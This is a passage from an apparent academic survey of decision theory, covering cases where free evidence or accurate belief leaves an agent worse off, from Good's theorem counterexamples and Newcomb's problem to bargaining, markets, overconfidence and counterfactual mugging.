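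Causal decision theory values an act by what it would bring about. On this theory, if you don't look, you take the white box, which is worth 0.5 × $2 = $1. If you look, you become confident that the predictor foresaw that you would look, so you take the black box. Before looking, though, you think that box is only 50% likely to contain a dollar, so you expect looking to get you $0.50. So the theory implies that you should refuse to look, even though the weather has nothing to do with the money.

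At the window you learn the weather and also that you looked, which is evidence about what is in the boxes. People who don't look tend to find more money. But a causal decision theorist can't explain why the information is bad by saying that looking loses you money, since she holds that looking has no effect on what is already in the boxes.

In another counterexample, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence either way, and has put $1 in it. An onlooker hands you a note naming the box with the dollar, and you are 90% confident that the note is correct. If you ignore the note, you can expect to get $1. If you read it, you will follow it, and can expect only $0.90. Good's proof fails here because it values an uninformed choice by the expected utility of the best act. Each box, taken separately, is worth only $0.50 to you, but you expect to get $1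 because whichever box you pick is probably the right one. Your own inclination is a better guide to the dollar's location than the note, so ignoring the note doesn't mean turning away from the truth.

Evidential decision theory values an act by how well things are likely to go given that the agent does it. It leads to a more expensive refusal of free information in Newcomb's problem. A clear box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected her to take both boxes. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. An evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box, which has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 to her.

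Now suppose she can look inside the opaque box first, and the predictor has taken this into account. Whatever she sees, taking both boxes will then be better by $1,000, so she will take both. The predictor has probably foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. The expected utility of looking is therefore 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, and she would pay up to $979,000 to avoid it. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes either way, so she gains nothing by looking and has no reason to avoid it.

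Causal decision theorists can object that the evidential agent is paying not to see a box whose contents she can't change. Her defenders can answer that people who refuse to look usually get a million dollars. The refusal alone doesn't settle the dispute, because causal decision theory also recommends not looking in the rain case.

### Doubting one's own reasoning

Good's proof requires the agent to be certain that she will conditionalise on what she learns. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that nobody should be certain of this, because whether someone will conditionalise is an empirical matter. She might have a stroke, or commit one of the fallacies that psychologists have found in other people. Neth adds that artificial agents can malfunction too.

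The following case adapts one of Neth's. Ann will see a coin tossed twice and can bet on the second toss. She doesn't know how the coin is biased, and thinks the second toss has a 2/3 chance of matching the first. She can make a small or large bet on either side, or not bet.

| | If she wins | If she loses | Value if her chance of winning is 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small bet | $1 | −$1 | $0.33 |
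| Large bet | $2 | −$10 | −$2 |

If she has to choose before the first toss, she can expect nothing better than 0. If she sees the first toss and conditionalises, she will make the small bet on a match and can expect $0.33. But suppose there is a probability ε that she will overreact and become 95% confident of a match. She will then make the large bet, which she now values at −$2. The expected value of watching the first toss is

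(1 − ε)/3 − 2ε

This is negative if ε is greater than 1/7, so she should look away. She maximises expected utility, and she may be a perfect reasoner who has some reason to doubt that she is.

Ann may refuse to watch even if she expects watching to make her beliefs more accurate. If ε is 0.25, watching the first toss is worth −$0.25. If she doesn't watch, her credence in heads on the second toss stays at ½, so her Brier penalty is 0.25. If she watches, her expected penalty is 0.222 if she conditionalises and 0.302 if she overreacts, for a weighted average of 0.242. She therefore expects watching to improve her accuracy slightly but lose her money, because the Brier score doesn't reflect how much overconfidence costs her in this decision.

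A free test can also harm an agent if she would act on a result too weak to justify changing her decision. The prospector's poor test, which is positive on 50% of plots with oil and 45% of plots without, is worth nothing to her if she reasons well. If she would overreact and drill after every positive result, the test would be worth −0.75. Neth suggests that people sometimes decline medical tests because they fear that they or their doctors will make too much of a small change.

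None of this counts against true belief, because the harm would come from a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. If Ann could rule out the large bets in advance, she should watch the first toss, since she would then make the small bet even if she were overconfident.

### A clock without numbers

An agent who is sure she will conditionalise may still have reason not to look if her eyesight is imprecise. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with one hand and no markings. The hand points in one of sixty directions, which we can number from 0 to 59. When the agent glances at the clock, she can see the hand's position only to within one place. If it points at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and she thinks these equally likely.

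You can buy two tickets for 60 cents each. One pays $1 if the hand is at an odd number, and the other pays $1 if it is at an even number. Before looking, you give each ticket a 50% chance of paying, so you buy neither. Suppose the hand is at 53. After a glance, you can narrow its position only to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so your credence in "even" rises to 2/3, and you buy the ticket for even and lose 60 cents. If the hand is at an even number, you buy the ticket for odd and also lose 60 cents. You know all this in advance, so you should refuse to look.

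A glance at an unmarked clock greatly improves your beliefs about where the hand is, but worsens your belief about whether it points to an odd or even minute. You can't correct the error by working out what must have produced your impression. If you could tell that your evidence was exactly "52, 53 or 54", you would know that the hand was at 53, but nobody can read an unmarked clock that precisely.

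Ahmed and Salow change the case to answer the objection that you could notice which ticket you want and buy the other one. In the new version, you see the hand for slightly longer when the number is odd, which lets you identify an odd number exactly, but you can't tell how long you were looking. If the number is odd, you correctly buy the ticket for odd and gain 40 cents. If it is even, you think odd is twice as likely, buy the same ticket and lose 60 cents. You always want the ticket for odd, so you learn nothing by noticing your preference, and on average you lose 10 cents by looking.

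The case depends on how sight works. If a glance at 53 made you 80% confident of 53, you would buy the right ticket. Some philosophers also hold that people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow reply that the principle of looking before you leap was supposed to be obvious, which it isn't if it depends on settling such questions. The reply is fair, but it shows only that the theorem might fail in this way, not that it often does.

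### Agents who are cautious about risk

Suppose the prospector follows Buchak's risk-weighted theory, with r(p) = p². At her credence of 0.3 she would walk away and get 0, but after a positive seismic test she would drill.

Before the test, this plan gives her a 0.24 chance of 100, a 0.69 chance of 0 and a 0.07 chance of −50. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

−50 + 0.93² × 50 + 0.24² × 100 = −50 + 43.2 + 5.8 = −1

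She prefers a guaranteed 0, so she refuses the free test and would pay almost 1 to avoid it. She objects to what she would do after a positive result, because she now thinks a small chance of a well doesn't make up for the risk of a dry hole. She doubts neither the test nor her own reasoning.

Neth names several critics who count such refusals against theories of this kind. Peter Wakker argued in 1988 that violating independence is irrational because agents who do so will turn down free information. Rachael Briggs and Arif Ahmed have raised a similar objection to Buchak's theory, and Buchak considers it a serious problem. She has suggested that refusing evidence may be epistemically irrational even when it is practically rational. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow deny that she can say this if caution about risk is rational at all, according to Ahmed and Salow.

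Ahmed and Salow don't take a side but point out a circularity in the objection. Evidence that doesn't settle a question can lead you further from the truth. Expected utility theory implies that the possible benefits always make up for this risk, but a theory that allows more caution may not. Someone who already doubts the independence axiom therefore has no neutral reason to think that free evidence is always welcome.

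Neth's examples also weaken the objection, because they show that expected-utility maximisers sometimes refuse free information too. But these maximisers refuse it only when they doubt how they will update. The cautious prospector refuses it even if she is certain that she will conditionalise perfectly, so Neth's examples do not fully answer the objection to her theory.

### Credences that are ranges

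Wheeler offers a different reason to think that having less information can be better. Suppose your credence that Germany will win the next World Cup is not a single number but a range from 0.1 to 0.9. Someone will toss a fair coin. You have a bet that wins €1 if Germany wins and the coin lands heads, or if Germany doesn't win and the coin lands tails. Otherwise you lose €1. You can pay 50 cents to get out of the bet.

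If you decide before you see the coin, the range doesn't matter. Whatever the probability p of a German win, the probability of a match is p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = ½. The bet is worth exactly 0, so you keep it. If you see the coin land heads, the events match only if Germany wins, so your credence in a match spreads out to the range from 0.1 to 0.9. If it lands tails, your credence spreads out to the same range, an effect statisticians call dilation.

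You now need a rule for choosing with imprecise credences. One such rule, gamma-maximin, selects the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. The lowest expected utility of the bet is now 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −€0.80, so you pay 50 cents to get out of it, whether the coin landed heads or tails. By looking at the coin, you exchange a bet worth 0 for a certain loss of 50 cents, though you paid nothing to look and updated by a standard rule. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, similarly argue that agents who represent their uncertainty by a set of probability functions are sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information.

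Wheeler concludes that the theorem applies more narrowly than Bayesians think. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, whom Neth cites, draw the opposite lesson. They object to theories that allow agents to avoid unknown chances, because these theories make it rational to avoid information.

*Can free evidence be bad?* defends imprecise credences and attributes the refusal of free information to decision rules like gamma-maximin. It compares the agent to a committee with one member for each probability function in her set. Good's theorem applies to each member, so each would want the information if she alone were making the later decision. They agree to refuse it only because they know how the committee will choose afterwards.

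The paper favours a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if every member ranks the same alternative above it. This rule lets you either keep the bet or pay to leave it after the coin lands. The paper proves that the rule never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence. But the rule sometimes permits her to, so its defenders must still accept some conflict with the idea that paying for ignorance is irrational.

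### Infinitely many possible results

The theorem can also fail when an agent's credences aren't countably additive. Countable additivity, which probability theorists usually assume, means that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Savage's axioms don't guarantee this, and the statistician Bruno de Finetti rejected it. Without it, an agent can consider every positive whole number equally likely. She must then give each number a credence of 0, because if she gave each the same larger credence, the credences of enough numbers would add up to more than 1.

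Suppose each plot has a serial number. If there is oil, the number is 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼, 3 with probability ⅛ and so on. If there is no oil, every positive whole number is equally likely. The prospector reads the number n. Her credence in oil is now

0.3 × (½)ⁿ / (0.3 × (½)ⁿ + 0.7 × 0) = 1

She becomes certain there is oil and drills, whatever number she reads. But before reading it she values drilling at −5, so she would pay up to 5 not to read it. In the table behind Good's proof, the entries for drilling now add up to 30 instead of the row total of −5, because her 0.7 credence in no oil isn't counted in any column.

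Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld have studied refusals of this kind. In a passage that Neth quotes, they say that expected utility theory with a single, countably additive probability function is the only theory they know of on which agents never pay to avoid free data. They leave open whether a theory of rational choice must meet that standard. The example gives an agent little reason to avoid evidence in practice. If the serial number has any upper limit, however large, there are finitely many results and the theorem applies again.

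### Letting the choice depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow propose replacing the advice to look before you leap with a weaker principle, which they call Conditionality. It says that a rational agent will make her act depend on the true answer to a question whenever she can do so for free. She chooses in advance what to do given each answer, and she can choose to do the same thing whatever the answer. She therefore keeps all her original options, and adding options can't make the best one worse. The argument assumes only that her preferences rank the options consistently, so it doesn't rely on independence.

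Suppose a machine can detect the position of the unmarked hand and buy a ticket for you. You would set it to buy the ticket for odd when the number is odd and the ticket for even when it is even, gaining 40 cents every time. Looking at the clock yourself doesn't guarantee this gain, because your choice then depends on the hand's position in the wrong way.

The cautious prospector could use a machine that reads the seismic test and drills according to her instructions. She values "drill if the result is positive" at −1 and "never drill" at 0, so she would instruct it never to drill. The machine is worth nothing to her, but it can't hurt her, whereas seeing a positive result herself would lead her to drill. For a prospector with the risk function r(p) = p, the same machine is worth 20.5, as much as the test, even if she never learns the result.

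## When does knowing more leave an agent worse off among other agents?

The cautious prospector refuses a free test because of how she herself would act on the result. Among other agents, information can harm even someone who uses it perfectly, because the others may act differently once they know she has it.

### A game in which ignorance pays

The game theorist Martin Osborne devised an example that Wheeler sets out in full. Rose chooses a row, T or B, and at the same time Colin chooses a column, L, M or R. There are two equally likely states. Each cell gives Rose's utility and then Colin's, and ε is between 0 and ½.

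| State 1 | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 2ε | 1, 0 | 1, 3ε |
| B | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

| State 2 | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 2ε | 1, 3ε | 1, 0 |
| B | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

Suppose neither player knows the state, and both know this. L gives Colin 2ε if Rose plays T and 2 if she plays B. M and R each give him something in only one of the two states, so on average they give him 1.5ε if she plays T and 1.5 if she plays B. L is therefore his best choice whatever she does. Rose can work this out, so she plays B, and they each get 2.

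Now suppose Colin learns the state for free, and Rose knows that he has. Whatever Rose does, R gives him more than L in state 1, and M gives him more than L in state 2. Rose still doesn't know the state, but she knows that Colin won't play L, so B would give her nothing. She therefore plays T, which guarantees her 1. Colin gets 3ε, which is less than 1.5. If ε is 0.1, learning the state has reduced his utility from 2 to 0.3.

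Someone deciding alone could ignore the information, but Colin can't get his payoff of 2 back by ignoring it, because Rose has no reason to believe that he will. If she did believe it and played B, he would get 3 by using the information and only 2 by ignoring it.

In *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*, Liu considers a version in which Colin knows the state but Rose wrongly believes that he doesn't. She plays B, he plays R or M to suit the state, and he gets 3. So Rose's reaction to his knowledge is what makes him worse off, and information he gains without her suspecting it only helps him.

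But Colin may find it hard to convince Rose that he doesn't know the state. If she thinks there is a probability q that he knows it, B is worth 2(1 − q) to her, so she plays it only if q is below ½. Suppose she knows that he could look in secret without reducing his payoff. Looking would get him 3 instead of 2 if she plays B, and 3ε instead of 2ε if she plays T, so she will assume that he has looked and play T. Colin gets his 2 only if he can't find out the state and Rose knows that he can't.

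### Ignorance as a commitment

Colin's ignorance works like an unbreakable promise to play L. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a bargainer often gains by visibly giving up some freedom of choice. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total. If the seller would rather take $16,000 than keep the house, he has to accept it.

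Ignorance can give the buyer the same advantage as the bet. Schelling imagines a culture in which final offers are binding, and we can suppose that the two men bargain by letter. If the buyer can receive letters before he makes his own offer, the seller can write first and commit himself to $19,000. The buyer will then pay, since a gain of $1,000 is better than none. But suppose the buyer has signed a final offer of $16,000 and gone to sea, where no letter can reach him. A seller who knows this can only accept the offer or lose the sale. The buyer saves $3,000 because he could not receive a true and relevant message.

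This works only if the seller knows that the buyer is out of reach. If he doesn't, he may sign a final offer of $19,000 himself, and then they can't make a sale.

### Giving knowledge away by trading

George Akerlof's 1970 study of used cars, which Wheeler also discusses, shows how knowledge can spoil a trade. Suppose half of a dealer's cars are good. A good car is worth $8,000 to him and $10,000 to a customer, and a bad one is worth $1,000 to him and $2,000 to a customer. If nobody can tell the good cars from the bad, a car is worth on average $4,500 to the dealer and $6,000 to the customer. At a price of $5,250, each can expect to gain $750.

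If the dealer can tell the cars apart and customers know it, the market for good cars disappears. He won't sell a good car for less than $8,000, but customers won't pay that much for a car that might be good or bad, since the average car is worth only $6,000 to them. So he sells only the bad cars. If they sell for $1,500, he gains $500 on half of his cars, or $250 a car on average, which is $500 less than he would gain if he couldn't tell them apart. Dealers address this problem by certifying their cars and offering warranties, but Wheeler points out that making dealers as ignorant as their customers would also work.

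*Freemium Model for Information Provision* (2026) gives an example in which an insurer can buy information about whether a customer will suffer a loss. If the insurer knew for certain, it would offer a policy only to customers who wouldn't suffer one. But then anyone who received an offer could infer that she was safe, and she would pay nothing for the policy. The insurer is therefore unwilling to buy any information, however likely the loss was to begin with.

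### News that comes before the contract

Information that everyone receives can also make everyone worse off. Suppose two farmers face a year that is equally likely to be wet or dry. The first will harvest 100 bushels if it is wet and none if it is dry, while the second will harvest 100 if it is dry and none if it is wet. For each farmer, the utility of a harvest is the square root of the number of bushels, so both are risk-averse.

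| | Wet | Dry | Expected utility of each farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 100 and 0 | 0 and 100 | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 |
| Contract to share equally | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | √50, or about 7.1 |

Both farmers want the contract before they know the weather. If a forecaster announces the weather before they sign, the lucky farmer has no reason to share, so each farmer's expected utility before the announcement is back at 5. Each would give up to 25 of his 50 bushels to keep the forecaster quiet until they had signed.

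Public information can leave people worse off if it arrives before they can insure against what it reveals, which economists call the Hirshleifer effect. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, argued that a community of risk-averse people would pay someone who knew the future not to reveal it before they could trade. News about the coming harvest, for example, doesn't change the total harvest and only adds the risk, for each person, that what he owns will lose value before he can insure it.

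The announcement does no harm if it comes after the farmers have signed. Even before then, they may welcome it if they can act on it. If the unlucky farmer could replant in time to save more than about 17 bushels, both farmers would prefer to hear the forecast, even though it would prevent the contract. Hirshleifer likewise notes that better production decisions have to be weighed against the extra risk.

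One trader can still profit from the news if no one else learns it. In Hirshleifer's numerical example, everyone will have 200 units of corn in one state and 80 in the other. Someone who alone learns that the first state is coming can sell his claim to the 80 units, which he knows is worthless, and raise his 200 units to about 333. If everybody learns it at once, prices adjust immediately and they all end up with 200. Traders may therefore spend a lot on information that is of no use to them as a group.

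A public signal can leave an agent worse off even when nobody is trading. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) describes Ann, who wants her action to match both the facts and what Bob does, while Bob also wants to match Carol. Bob relies heavily on a public signal because he knows that Carol has seen it too. This can pull his action away from the facts, so Ann may be worse off even though she knows more. This happens when Bob cares a lot about matching Carol and Ann cares somewhat, but not too much, about matching Bob.

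### Overconfidence in contests

Colin and the farmers benefit from lacking a true belief, not from holding a false one. Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, built a model in which false beliefs are an advantage. Two individuals can each claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, she gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger gets the resource. Each claims it if she thinks she is the stronger. She is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate her rival's strength, always by the same amount, and may also have a constant bias about her own. Individuals with more successful biases leave more descendants or attract more imitators. Nobody can see anyone else's bias, so overconfidence doesn't work by scaring rivals off.

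Suppose the misjudgement is always one unit. An unbiased individual who is half a unit stronger than her rival will think she is weaker half the time, and give up a resource she could have won. If she overrates herself by one unit, she always claims it. But when she is one and a half units weaker, the same overconfidence makes her claim it half the time, and she loses c each time. Overconfidence benefits her overall if the resource is valuable enough compared with the cost of fighting.

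If r is more than 1.5 times c, the only stable population is one in which everyone overrates herself by exactly the size of the misjudgement. If r is less than a third of c, an underconfident population is stable. Between these values, overconfident and underconfident individuals can coexist, while an unbiased population is stable only if misjudgements are small. Johnson and Fowler also ran simulations in which the size of the misjudgement varied. Overconfidence then prevailed if r was above about 0.7 times c, underconfidence prevailed below that, and an unbiased population was stable only exactly at the threshold.

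The weakness of this argument for false belief is that it requires everyone to follow the same crude rule, "claim if you think you are stronger". Someone who knows her own strength and claims whenever her rival seems less than one unit stronger will make exactly the same claims as the individual who overrates herself by one unit. Johnson and Fowler describe overconfidence as a shortcut that yields the same behaviour as a more demanding calculation of risk. The shortcut may well take less effort, but an agent who can do the calculation doesn't need it. They also warn that a bias that once helped may now be harmful, for example in war, where the losses from conflict may have grown relative to the prize.

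An agent may also gain by misleading others without misleading herself. Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016), in *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game*, let overconfidence and bluffing evolve together among individuals in a social network. Bluffing tended to reach a higher level than overconfidence but was generally less resistant to punishment.

### A firm that misjudges its market

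If rivals can recognise who is making a mistake, a false belief can work like Schelling's bet. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) gives the example of two firms that each choose how much to produce. Production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus the total quantity, plus random variation. If both firms know this, each produces 4 units, so the price is 4 and each firm earns 16.

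Now suppose one firm believes that each extra unit lowers the price by only 0.5 instead of 1. It knows how much its rival produces, and uses the prices it sees to estimate what the price would be if nobody produced anything. The two firms settle at the following point:

1. The mistaken firm produces 6 units, because it underestimates how much this will lower the price.
2. Its rival, which understands the market, sees that the best reply is 3 units.
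3. The price is 12 − 9 = 3, so the mistaken firm earns 18 and its rival earns 9.
4. The mistaken firm concludes that the price would be 7.5 if nobody produced anything, since 7.5 − 0.5 × 9 = 3. On those figures, producing 6 units really is its best reply to 3.

The average price matches what the mistaken firm expects, so it sees no reason to change its mind. With its rival producing 3 units, it could earn 20.25 by producing 4.5, but its mistake leads it to produce 6 and earn 18. However, the rival produces only 3 units because it expects the mistaken firm to produce 6. An accurate firm could also earn 18 if it could publicly commit to 6 units in advance.

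A larger error is not always better. If the firm thinks that each unit lowers the price by 0.25, it produces 8 units and again earns 16. If it overestimates the effect on the price, it produces too little and earns less than 16.

He and Libgober also prove a more general result, for agents who face several kinds of game. Suppose that in at least one of these games, an accurate agent would do better by committing to a move and letting a rational opponent respond. Then, under some technical conditions, there is a false picture of the world whose first few adherents will outperform an accurate population. They construct one based on an "illusion of control", in which agents believe that their results depend only on their own actions. These agents still learn from experience, which lets them adopt a different illusion for each game. In some environments they need this flexibility, because no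 single fixed error would beat accuracy in all the games taken together.

A mistaken belief gives an agent no advantage if nobody responds to it. He and Libgober show that no error outperforms accurate beliefs when an agent's results don't depend on anyone else's actions. Accurate agents also never do worse than mistaken ones in a single kind of game if agents correctly anticipate how others play but can't tell which type they are facing. To benefit from a mistake, an agent has to rule out something that an accurate agent would take seriously, just as Schelling's buyer has to rule out paying $17,000. Merely considering more possibilities than the facts allow doesn't help her.

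The error is also less profitable when it is common. If every firm in the example thinks an extra unit lowers the price by 0.5, each produces 4.8 units and earns 11.52, well below the 16 that accurate firms earn from one another. But an accurate firm that entered this market would earn only 10.24, because the mistaken firms would still produce a lot against it. Firms can therefore be stuck with a mistake that makes them all poorer.

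### Cooperation through misperceived payoffs

In other models, misperception makes a whole group better off. *Evolving useful delusions* (Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz, 2014) simulates 500 agents, each with three neighbours. Neighbours play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each can give up some payoff to raise the other's by more. If a helper loses 3 and the neighbour gains 13, two agents who help each other get 10 each, and two who refuse get 0. But each does better by refusing, whatever the other does.

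The agents can't see these payoffs. Each inherits a perception of the payoffs from its parent, with occasional small mutations, and learns from experience how often its neighbours help. It then does whatever maximises its expected payoff according to that perception, but the real payoffs determine who reproduces. In each cycle a tenth of the agents die, and the neighbours of each vacant place compete to fill it with their offspring.

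When the benefit of helping was 13/3 times the cost, as in the example, most agents evolved a perception on which helping was the only rational choice, and none perceived the game correctly. When the benefit was only 19/9 times the cost, most agents evolved a roughly correct perception of the game, and cooperation collapsed. In theory, the change should come when the benefit is three times the cost.

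Misperception can spread because agents interact and reproduce locally. Offspring live next to their parents, so an agent who helps tends to have neighbours who help too. Kaznatcheev and colleagues note that cooperation won't emerge in this game without this local structure. The misperception benefits the group, but in the short term an agent who suddenly saw the real payoffs could exploit its neighbours and do better than any of them.

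In *Perceptual Rationality*, Salahshour (2025) applies the same approach to larger groups. In his model, each person can pay 1 into a fund that is multiplied and shared equally. In a group of five whose contributions are tripled, a person who pays in 1 gets back only 0.6 from her own contribution. She contributes if she perceives her personal benefit as greater than the cost. These perceptions evolve, which can produce a constantly changing mixture of types, some of which exploit others. Salahshour finds that this diversity often reduces contributions, especially when each contributor gets little back.

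These agents may not have false beliefs. Kaznatcheev and colleagues say that an inherited perception may represent a misperception, an ingrained belief or an emotional bias such as a dislike of inequality. An agent who knew the real payoffs but also cared about its neighbour's could behave in the same way. If it gave its neighbour's payoff of 13 half the weight of its own, helping would be worth 6.5 − 3 = 3.5 to it, so it would help without being wrong about anything. The simulations give strong reason to doubt that selection favours agents who care only about their own payoffs, but much less reason to think that it favours false beliefs.

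### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, a case Vladimir Nesov described in 2009, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, but only if she predicted that you would have paid her on tails. You know the arrangement and that her predictions are reliable. The coin has landed tails, and she is asking for the money.

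| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the toss, paying is clearly the better policy. People who would pay can expect to do better than people who wouldn't, as long as the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time.

Once you know that the coin landed tails, causal decision theory implies that you should refuse, because paying would cost you $100 and bring you no benefit. Evidential decision theory has the same implication, because you already know that there is no prize, so paying isn't evidence of one. If you conditionalise and then maximise expected utility, you will therefore refuse, even though by your own earlier estimate this disposition costs you $4,950 on average.

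Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, by contrast, the agent pays the $100. She chooses the policy that has the highest expected utility by her original credences, and carries it out whatever she sees.

You can pay without doubting that the coin landed tails, so the case for paying doesn't show that conditionalising is a mistake. If a stranger who hasn't seen the coin offers you an even-money bet on tails, you should take it, and you would see no reason to if your credence were still ½. The updateless agent takes it too, because her best policy includes betting on tails after seeing tails, and she uses what she sees to tell which part of that policy applies.

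In the proof of Good's theorem, the agent finds the best act for each possible result separately. This works because what she would do after one result doesn't affect what she gets after another. In counterfactual mugging it does, because an agent who would refuse to pay on tails doesn't get the $10,000 on heads. The problem therefore comes from choosing separately for each result, which she can stop doing without giving up any true belief.

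Many philosophers still think you should refuse. They accept that it would be good to be the kind of person who pays, and that you should bind yourself to pay if you get the chance before the toss. But if you haven't bound yourself, they see no reason to hand over $100 for a prize you now know you can't get. This is the same dispute as the one over decision-tree separability in the money-pump arguments. Anyone who thinks a rational choice depends only on what the agent can still get must agree that you should refuse.

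Another difficulty for the updateless view is deciding how far back an agent should go for her original credences. Suppose the predictor uses a remote digit of π instead of a coin, and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. You calculate that it is odd. To justify paying, you would have to judge your policy by the credences you had before the calculation, when you didn't know a mathematical truth. Someone who had always known the digit would have no such credences to go back to, and it isn't clear whether she should pay.

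## Can a false belief be useful in itself?

Levinstein's argument that accurate credences lead to better choices assumes that a credence affects an agent's life only through the choices she bases on it. But beliefs often affect people in other ways. Confidence can steady a climber's feet, keep a student working when she is tempted to stop, or make the week before an exam result more pleasant. Unlike the benefits of overconfidence in a contest, these benefits don't depend on having a rival, so they might give even an agent on her own a reason to believe something false.

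### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

William James imagined a climber who can escape from a mountain ledge only by a dangerous leap. He will probably make it if he trusts himself, but fall if he hesitates. James wrote that when you have faith in your success, "your feet are nerved to its accomplishment", a line that Bénabou and Tirole (2002) used as the epigraph to *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*.

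Suppose the climber succeeds 90% of the time if his credence in success is above one half, and 30% of the time otherwise. Credences of 0.9 and 0.3 would then each be accurate if he held them. He is much better off with 0.9, which doesn't require him to believe anything false.

If a climber's chance of making a leap rises gradually with his confidence, he may gain a little from a false belief. Suppose that when his credence in success is q, his chance of success is 0.5 + 0.4q. His credence is then accurate only at about 0.83. If he is certain of success instead, his chance rises to 0.9, a gain of about 0.07. A climber with no confidence would gain more, about 0.33, by becoming accurate. This calculation assumes that the climber has to leap. If he could wait for rescue, certainty might make him leap when it was safer to stay.

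A patient who takes a placebo, such as a sugar pill, and expects to recover may feel less pain. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, discuss an explanation by the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. Fighting an illness uses resources the body may need later, so the body does better to hold back until there are signs of safety, and medical care is one of the best signs. A fake pill triggers the response by mistake, much as saccharin satisfies a taste that evolved for sugar. Although the patient is wrong about what is in the pill, she may be right that she will feel better after taking it.

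### Confidence and weak will

Bénabou and Tirole study someone who plans to do a hard task and then puts it off. On the day, the task costs her an effort of c. It succeeds with probability θ and then brings her a later benefit of V. She multiplies later benefits by a discount factor δ. When the day comes, she also gives extra weight to whatever is immediate, so she multiplies later benefits again by β, a number below 1. This gives her two different thresholds:

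- When she plans ahead, she wants to do the task if θ > c/(δV).
- On the day, she does it only if θ > c/(βδV).

Suppose c is 30, V is 100, δ is 1 and β is 0.6, so the thresholds are 0.3 and 0.5. If her real chance of success is 0.4, the task is worth 40 − 30 = 10 to her when she plans it. On the day, the benefit feels worth only 24, so she gives up. If she wrongly believed that her chance was 0.6, the benefit would feel worth 36 and she would do the task. But if her real chance were 0.2, the same belief would lead her to do the task at an average loss of 10.

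When she decides, she will multiply the benefit by β, which here is 0.6. From her earlier point of view, the ideal belief on the day is therefore θ/β, where θ is the real chance, because her optimism then cancels out her impatience. If the real chance is 0.4, the ideal belief is 0.67. If β is 1, the ideal belief equals the real chance.

This false belief helps her only because it makes up for another fault, which she could also deal with directly. If she had promised to pay a friend 7 on the spot for giving up, she would do the task without believing anything false. A student who only needs to pass, by contrast, has a reason to underrate her ability, because she may slack off if she thinks she is good at the subject. Psychologists call underrating oneself in this way defensive pessimism.

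Someone with a weak will may also want to avoid accurate feedback. Suppose her chance of success is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. Without feedback her credence is 0.6, so she does the task and gains 30 on average. If she learned her real chance, she would give up whenever it was 0.4, and her average gain would fall to 25. Good's theorem doesn't apply to her, because it assumes that she will choose later by the utilities she has now. Bénabou and Tirole use this motive to explain why some people take performance-impairing drugs before an intelligence test, since a bad result is then weak evidence about their ability.

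Often the bad news has already arrived, and she can only try to forget it. But if she knows that she tends to forget bad news, she can't be reassured by remembering none. Let g be the probability that there was no bad news, and λ the probability that she remembers bad news if there was some. When she remembers none, the probability that there really was none is

g / (g + (1 − g)(1 − λ))

If bad news is as likely as not and she always forgets it, the chance that there was none is only ½ when she remembers none. Her credence in success is then 0.6 whatever happened. That is enough to get her to work when the task costs 30, but if it costs 40, her threshold on the day is 0.67 and she never works. If she remembered accurately, she would work whenever her chance was 0.8, for an average gain of 20. Because she forgets bad news, she can't be confident even when there was none. Charles Darwin avoided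 this problem by immediately writing down any fact that went against his results, because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones.

### The pleasure of looking forward

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, ask which beliefs would make a person's life go best if she enjoys looking forward to good things. In a simple version of their model, she makes a choice in one period and gets the outcome in the next. Leaving out discounting, her average well-being over the two periods is

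W = ½ Ê[u] + ½ E[u]

An agent with wrong credences doesn't know that they are wrong, so she chooses the act with the highest Ê[u], its expected utility according to those credences. She enjoys Ê[u] as anticipation, but on average she gets E[u], the act's expected utility according to the real chances.

Suppose the prospector enjoys anticipation in this way, and the real chance of oil is 0.3. With an accurate credence she does not drill, and W is 0. If she is certain there is oil, she drills. She looks forward to 100 and gets −5 on average, so W is ½ × 100 + ½ × (−5) = 47.5. But if a dry hole had a utility of −500, drilling would be worth −320 on average. If she were certain of oil, W would then be ½ × 100 + ½ × (−320) = −110, and she would be better off with an accurate credence.

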